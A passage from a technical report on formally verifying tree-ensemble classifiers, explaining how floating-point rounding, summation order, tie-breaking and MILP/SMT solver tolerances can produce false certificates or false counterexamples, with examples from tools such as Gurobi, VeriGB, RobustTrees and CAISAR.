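A random forest's division by the number of trees also preserves order, so a verifier can divide its bounds the same way if it does so at the same point in the calculation as the program. Suppose ten trees each return a probability of 1. If the program adds first, the average is exactly 1. If it divides first, it adds 0.1 ten times and gets about 1.00000012 in float32 and 0.9999999999999999 in float64. The float32 result violates the property that a probability never exceeds 1, which Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani mention VoTE can check.

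Adding first is exact here because the values are whole numbers. A forest in which each tree casts one whole vote can sum as many as 2^24 votes in float32 without rounding. Silva, another tree verifier, uses 32-bit integer leaf values. *Scaling up Memory-Efficient Formal Verification Tools for Tree Ensembles* reports that VoTE normalises such values to 64-bit floating-point numbers, which can reintroduce rounding.

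Boosted ensembles often need steps beyond summing the leaf values. PyMoose, a Python library that can evaluate tree ensembles, lets the user set a learning rate, which rescales every leaf value, and a base score, which is a constant added to the total. Rescaling at prediction time adds one rounding per tree. The base score counts as one more value in the sum, and its position there can greatly affect the rounding error.

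For example, suppose a model predicts house prices from a base score of 300,000, and 500 trees each add 0.01. Float32 numbers near 300,000 are 0.03125 apart. If the program starts with the base score, every addition rounds back to 300,000 and the trees have no effect. If it adds the base score last, as Treelite's C code does, the prediction is 300,005. This can happen with fairly ordinary numbers and without an attacker. The difference of 5 is within the error bound, which is about 9.

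Classifiers may also turn scores into probabilities with softmax. In real arithmetic this never changes which class is highest, but in floating point it can create a tie. For example, two classes may have scores of 0 and 10^-9, which are distinct in float32. Softmax typically subtracts the higher score from both and applies the exponential function. The exponential of −10^-9 rounds to 1 in float32, so both classes get a probability of 0.5. If the software picks the label from the probabilities, it may return the class with the lower score.

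A verifier therefore has to account for whether the label comes from the scores or the probabilities, and for how the software breaks ties. Many programs break them by choosing the first class in the list. Verifiers differ in how they treat a score of exactly zero. To prove that an input stays in the negative class, Devos and colleagues require the largest score to be below zero, while Chen and colleagues search for a score above zero and so allow zero. Exact ties are common in forests that count votes. If ten of twenty trees vote yes, adding the votes and then dividing by twenty gives 0.5, but dividing each vote before adding gives 0.49999999999999994 in float64, which fails a threshold of "at least 0.5".

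### Sums on parallel hardware

Running the same model file in another program can change the order of addition. According to Treelite, the Forest Inference Library in Nvidia's RAPIDS cuML and a prediction server for CPUs and GPUs both use its format. Programs like these may split the trees among several threads and then combine the partial totals.

If the grouping is fixed and known, a verifier can use the same grouping, because monotonicity holds for any grouping. Parallel addition can also be more accurate. In the 500-tree example, adding in pairs puts each value through only nine additions, which lowers the float32 error bound from 0.0015 to about 0.00003. *A Second-Moment Theory for Floating-Point Reduction Trees* models how the grouping affects the average squared error of a sum. This can help a developer choose an accurate grouping, but a certificate requires a worst-case bound.

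If threads add their results in whatever order they finish, the deployed model may not have a single score for each cell. In the illustration, adding A and B first gives 0 when x is below 0.5, while adding A and C first, or B and C first, gives 1. The same input could get different labels on different runs, so testing one input from the cell would not be enough. The verifier can instead use the error bound that holds for any order, but then it cannot certify scores close to the threshold.

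The developer can instead change the leaf values so that the order of addition no longer matters. In the 500-tree example, rounding each leaf value to the nearest multiple of 2^-18 would be enough. Every partial sum is then a whole number of these units, at most about 13.1 million. Float32 can represent every whole number up to about 16.8 million, so it adds the values exactly in any order. Any base score would also have to be a multiple of 2^-18 and keep the total within that limit. Rounding changes each leaf value by at most 2^-19 and the total by less than 0.001. This produces a slightly different model, so the developer has to round the leaf values before verification and deploy the rounded ensemble.

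## Solver tolerances in tree verification

VoTE and Veritas search through an ensemble's leaves with algorithms written for trees. Other verifiers translate the ensemble into constraints and use a general-purpose MILP or SMT solver to determine which leaves an input can reach. MILP solvers allow small violations of every constraint, so they can place an input on the wrong side of a threshold that the deployed trees compare exactly.

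### Writing a tree as a MILP

Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, used a MILP to find the smallest change to an input that alters an ensemble's label. Each distinct test x < τ gets a binary variable p, which is 1 if the test is true. If a feature has the thresholds τ₁ < … < τ_K, the constraints p₁ ≤ … ≤ p_K ensure that an input below one threshold is also below every higher one. Each leaf gets a variable between 0 and 1, and the leaf variables of a tree must add up to 1. At every node,

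(sum of leaf variables on the true side) ≤ p ≤ 1 − (sum of leaf variables on the false side).

If a test's variable p is 1, every leaf variable on the test's false side must be 0, and if p is 0, every leaf variable on its true side must be 0. Once the solver has fixed all the tests, each tree has one leaf left. The score is the sum of each leaf variable times its leaf value.

Mišić (2017), in *Optimization of Tree Ensembles*, applied mixed-integer optimisation to a different task: choosing inputs, such as prices or drug compounds, that maximise an ensemble's prediction. Current software packages for this kind of optimisation can also encode verification problems. Gurobi's *Mixed Integer Formulations* describes one that gives each leaf a binary variable δ and requires exactly one δ per tree to be 1. For every threshold θ on the path to a leaf, the package adds a constraint that applies only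 if the solver chooses that leaf:

δ = 1 implies x ≤ θ, if the path goes left,
δ = 1 implies x ≥ θ + ε, if the path goes right.

A tree goes right when x > θ, but a MILP cannot express a strict inequality, so the encoding uses x ≥ θ + ε, where ε is a small constant. Gurobi's feasibility tolerance is 10^-6 by default, and the solver cannot distinguish θ + ε from θ if ε is smaller than that. The Gurobi package sets ε to 0 by default. PySCIPOpt-ML's *XGBoost Constraint* describes a similar package for SCIP, which has the same default.

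### Epsilon at zero

With ε at 0, an input exactly on a threshold satisfies the constraints for both branches. Suppose a tree returns 1 if x ≤ 0.5 and −1 otherwise, and the user wants to prove that the score is positive for x from 0.25 to 0.5. The property holds, but the solver can assign x = 0.5 to the right-hand leaf and report a false counterexample with a score of −1.

In its documentation for version 1.5.4, Gurobi defended the default by pointing out that the error corresponds to only a small change in the input. In the example, moving x slightly above 0.5 would give −1. Such an error is often acceptable when the aim is to find a good price.

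The argument can fail when several trees use the same threshold, because the encoding lets each tree choose its branch separately. For example:

| | x ≤ 0.5 | x > 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tree A | 2 | −1 |
| Tree B | −1 | 2 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 |

At x = 0.5, the solver can send tree A right and tree B left, giving a total score of −2 that no input produces. The encoding of Kantchelian and colleagues avoids this error by using one binary variable for identical tests.

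These extra behaviours do not make a certificate false, because the encoding with ε = 0 still includes every combination of leaves that a real input can reach. If none of these combinations violates the property, the property holds for the real-arithmetic ensemble. However, the extra behaviours may prevent the verifier from proving some true properties.

### Epsilon above the tolerance

A larger ε separates the branches but leaves a gap just above each threshold. Gurobi warns that this gap can make a model infeasible, meaning that no solution satisfies all the constraints. A user solving an optimisation problem would notice that something was wrong, but a verifier that searches for counterexamples treats infeasibility as proof that none exist, so the same fault produces a false certificate.

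Suppose ε is 10^-5 and the user checks the single tree above for x between 0.25 and 0.500005. The solver requires x ≥ 0.50001 for the right-hand leaf. The region ends 5 × 10^-6 below that bound, a gap too large for the solver's tolerance to allow, so the solver rules out the leaf and the verifier certifies a positive score. But the region contains 83 float32 numbers above 0.5, and the deployed tree returns −1 for all of them.

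If the region extended to 0.75, the solver would still find the leaf, because many inputs beyond the gap reach it. The solver can miss a combination of leaves when only inputs inside the gap reach that combination. This can happen at the edge of the region, as here, or between two nearby thresholds anywhere in the region.

The gap is harmless if no possible input lies in it. For a feature that takes only whole numbers, x > 3.5 means the same as x ≥ 4, so ε can be as large as 0.5. For 8-bit images with pixel values k/255, the verifier can first move each threshold to the midpoint between neighbouring pixel values without changing any prediction. The nearest pixel value is then about 0.002 away, so an ε of 0.001 excludes no pixel values. Float32 values can be much closer together. Just above 0.5, they are 6 × 10^-8 apart, which is far less than Gurobi's default tolerance.

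### Thresholds closer together than the tolerance

Suppose tree A splits at 0.5 and tree B splits at 0.5 + 2^-21, or about 0.50000048. Eight float32 inputs lie above the first threshold and at or below the second. The table shows which combinations the solver can choose.

| Tree A | Tree B | Inputs that do this | ε = 0 | ε = 10^-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | Up to 0.5 | Allowed | Allowed |
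| Right | Left | Eight float32 numbers | Allowed | Excluded |
| Right | Right | Above 0.50000048 | Allowed | Allowed |
| Left | Right | None | Allowed | Excluded |

With ε at 0, the solver can pick an x between the thresholds that violates both constraints in the last row by less than 10^-6. Because the violation is split between the two constraints, this works for thresholds up to 2 × 10^-6 apart. With ε at 10^-5, the solver correctly rejects the impossible combination but also excludes the eight real inputs, so the certificate is false if the score is negative only for those inputs.

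RobustTrees, software that Hongge Chen and colleagues released with their 2019 work on training robust trees, includes an implementation of the MILP by Kantchelian and colleagues. According to its documentation, floating-point errors in exporting a model from XGBoost can leave thresholds in the model file less than 10^-8 apart.

Kantchelian and colleagues need a constant similar to ε to measure distance, though not to choose a leaf. Real arithmetic has no largest number below a threshold, so they use a "guard value" of 10^-4 to step past it. A step that large could also cross the next threshold. According to the RobustTrees documentation, if the user rounds thresholds to multiples of 10^-6, the guard value should be below 5 × 10^-7, which is 200 times smaller than 10^-4. The distance to a point one guard value past the threshold also slightly exceeds the true minimum, so a verifier would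 have to subtract the guard value from that distance before certifying it as a radius.

Gurobi describes a related problem with thresholds near zero. The solver treats a threshold as 0 if its magnitude is below the feasibility tolerance. The optional safety_floor setting moves such thresholds away from zero, but this changes the model. With a floor of 10^-6, a threshold of 3 × 10^-7 becomes 10^-6, and inputs between the two values switch branches. Multiplying the feature and its thresholds by a power of two would avoid this change, because the multiplication is exact unless a value overflows. With a factor of 2^20, the threshold in this example becomes about 0.31.

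A verifier can avoid all these problems by keeping the feature values out of the solver. It sorts a feature's K thresholds, which divide the feature's range into K + 1 intervals, and numbers the intervals from 0 to K. The solver then chooses an interval number r instead of a value for x. With tests of the form x ≤ θ, going left at the third threshold means r ≤ 2 and going right means r ≥ 3. These conditions are one unit apart, however close the thresholds are. The ordered binary variables of Kantchelian and colleagues have the same effect. Before starting the solver, the verifier compares the region's edges with the thresholds exactly and rules out intervals that the region does not reach.

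### Scores near the decision threshold

Even when every branch is exact, the score constraint can admit false counterexamples. Kantchelian and colleagues assign the positive class when the score is above 0, but their search for a positive input near a negative one requires only a score of at least 0, because the solver cannot express a strict inequality. An input with a score of exactly 0 therefore counts as a successful attack even though its label has not changed. With a tolerance of 10^-6, a score of −5 × 10^-7 can count too. If the verifier instead required a score of at least 10^-5, it would miss real counterexamples with scores between 0 and about 10^-5.

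Small errors in the leaf variables also affect the score. If each of 500 trees has a leaf value of 0.1 and each leaf variable is off by 10^-6, the score can change by up to 5 × 10^-5. With a leaf value of 2^24, as in the earlier three-tree example, a single leaf variable of 0.999999 instead of 1 changes the score by about 17. The verifier can correct the score of a reported counterexample by adding up the chosen leaf values in the deployed model's number format and summation order.

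To certify a region, a verifier often uses a solver to find the lowest score in it. The solver tracks the best solution found so far and a lower bound on the scores of all possible solutions. The difference between the two is the optimality gap, and the solver stops once the gap is small enough. For example, it might stop with a best score of 0.004 and a lower bound of −0.003. The certificate must rely on the lower bound, because a verifier that treats 0.004 as the minimum would certify a positive score even though an input with a score of −0.002 might exist.

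Kantchelian and colleagues found a large gap when they attacked a 1,000-tree ensemble they had trained to resist small changes. Gurobi was still searching after a day, so they reported the nearest successful attack it had found within an hour. That distance is an upper bound on the ensemble's robustness, since a closer attack may exist.

The solver computes even the lower bound in floating point, so rounding errors can make it too high, as they did for networks. Checking a solver's bounds in exact arithmetic works for trees as well. To cover the deployed model, the checked bound must also exceed the possible rounding error of the sum, which was about 0.0015 for the 500-tree float32 example, or 30 times the error from the leaf variables.

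### Exact arithmetic in SMT solvers

SMT solvers can handle strict inequalities and rational numbers exactly, so an SMT encoding needs neither ε nor a feasibility tolerance. *Verifying Robustness of Gradient Boosted Models* (Einziger, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) introduced VeriGB, which encodes each leaf as its value and the tests on the path to it. Each tree is encoded as a choice between its leaves, and the ensemble's output is the sum of the chosen values. VeriGB passes this formula and the negated robustness property to the solver Z3.

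Devos, Meert and Davis (2020), in *Verifying Tree Ensembles by Reasoning about Potential Instances*, use a more compact formula that follows the branches of the tree. A tree that returns 1 below 5 and 2 otherwise becomes

(A < 5 and W = 1) or (A ≥ 5 and W = 2),

where A is the feature and W is the tree's output. At A = 5, only the second part can be true. If Z3 runs out of time, the program splits the input region in two and tries again. A proof for one part remains valid even if the program never finishes the others, and the whole region is certified once every part has a proof.

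The exactness can make verification slow. Einziger and colleagues ran VeriGB with a ten-minute limit on each of 200 MNIST images, allowing every pixel to change by 1 on a scale from 0 to 255. The results below are for ensembles with a tree-count setting of 100.

| Depth | Proved robust | Counterexample found | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 39.5% | 60% | 0.5% |
| 8 | 29% | 29.5% | 41.5% |
| 10 | 15% | 25% | 60% |

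The proofs apply to the ensemble in real arithmetic, so they miss the float32 counterexamples in the three-tree illustration. The verifier could cover the deployed sum by letting the output differ from the exact sum by up to the error bound. It could also describe each float32 addition bit by bit. That would be much easier than for a network, since 500 trees need only 499 additions.

The solver's constants must also match the numbers the model stores. For XGBoost, a threshold of 0.7 has to appear in the formula as its float32 value, not as 7/10. Even then, the solver may return a counterexample that float32 cannot represent, such as a fraction between two neighbouring float32 values.

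Even in exact arithmetic, VeriGB's formula can miss a label change caused by a tie. The formula requires another class to score strictly higher than the original one, but Einziger and colleagues suggest breaking ties by class number. Suppose the original class is 2 and a nearby input gives classes 1 and 2 equal scores. Software that picks the lower-numbered class would change the label to 1, and the formula would not detect the change. Requiring "at least as high" instead of "strictly higher" for classes numbered below the original one would fix this.

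### How CAISAR checks its translation

CAISAR translates XGBoost models into formulas over real numbers for Why3, a program-verification platform that can pass them to several solvers. *Add xgboost transformation in caisar* (Bobot, 2023) added the translation and a test program that computes each prediction twice, once from the model as CAISAR first reads it and once from the simplified trees that CAISAR uses to build the formula. The program prints an error unless the two results are exactly equal.

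This test can catch mistakes in simplifying the trees, such as swapped branches. It covers only the inputs the user supplies, and it does not evaluate the final formula. Both predictions come from CAISAR's own code, so the test cannot detect a misunderstanding of XGBoost that affects both.

The source code shows where such misunderstandings could arise. CAISAR 4.0 always sends missing values left, and its developers left a note in the code to check whether they can go right. The tree format in CAISAR 5.0 still allows only the left branch. Version 4.0 also sets the base score of binary logistic models to 0, which is correct if the base score is a probability of 0.5, since its log-odds are 0. But the date model from XGBoost's documentation adds a nonzero constant to every leaf value. Without this constant, the simplified tree would predict the positive class for the earlier dates, while XGBoost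 predicts the negative one. The test would report this difference only if CAISAR's other calculation included the constant.

Comparing the predictions with XGBoost's own would be a stronger test. PySCIPOpt-ML's get_error function makes this kind of comparison by running the solver's chosen input through the original trained model and returning the difference between the model's output and the solver's. If the solver finds no solution, the function has no input to test and raises an error. A verifier that searches for counterexamples would issue a certificate in exactly this case.

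### Counterexamples are easier to check than certificates

As with Veritas, a user can check a solver's counterexample by running it through the deployed model, but cannot check a certificate this way. The same difference appears in the theory. Kantchelian and colleagues prove that deciding whether any input gives an ensemble a positive score is NP-complete. They turn each clause of a logical formula into a tree that returns 1 if the clause is true and a large negative number if it is false, so the total is positive only if the input satisfies every clause. Anyone can quickly check whether a given input scores positive, but no known method always produces a short proof that no such input exists.

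The counterexample check has to use the deployed software. The RobustTrees documentation reports that some of its adversarial examples cross a threshold by so little that XGBoost's prediction function does not change the label. XGBoost's conversion of inputs to float32 could explain this. The developers added their own prediction function, which reads the exported trees, to confirm these examples. Confirming them this way shows that the solver and the exported trees agree, but the examples are still false for the deployed model.

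Rejecting a false counterexample does not prove the property, because the solver may have stopped before finding a real one. The verifier can rule out the false combination and continue. Chen and colleagues' result about overlapping boxes helps here: if no input reaches all the chosen leaves, at least two of their boxes do not overlap. The verifier can find such a pair, a and b, by exact comparison and add the constraint

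δ_a + δ_b ≤ 1.

In the example with two trees that both split at 0.5, this prevents the solver from sending tree A right and tree B left. The verifier can therefore keep ε at 0, which excludes no real inputs, and remove impossible combinations as they appear. It still needs a checked proof of the solver's final answer, or a second exact method that reaches the same conclusion.

Comparing two verifiers can reveal errors, provided they do not share the same faulty translation of the model. The RobustTrees documentation describes the verifier of Chen and colleagues as much faster than MILP and "very tight", which fits their average certified radii. A certificate from their verifier would be false if its radius exceeded the distance to a confirmed MILP counterexample. The averages cannot rule this out for individual inputs, and both methods could miss the same rounding error in the deployed model's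 sum.

In *The CAISAR Platform*, Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025) compare verifiers on other kinds of model. PyRAT and the specialised verifier SAVer gave matching answers on a benchmark of support vector machines, which classify inputs by comparing them with stored examples. After CAISAR added input and output scaling to small aircraft collision-avoidance networks, the verifier Marabou reported counterexamples to three properties that should have held. CAISAR writes its specifications in float64 but the networks use float32, and Alberti and colleagues say the influence of floating point needs further investigation.
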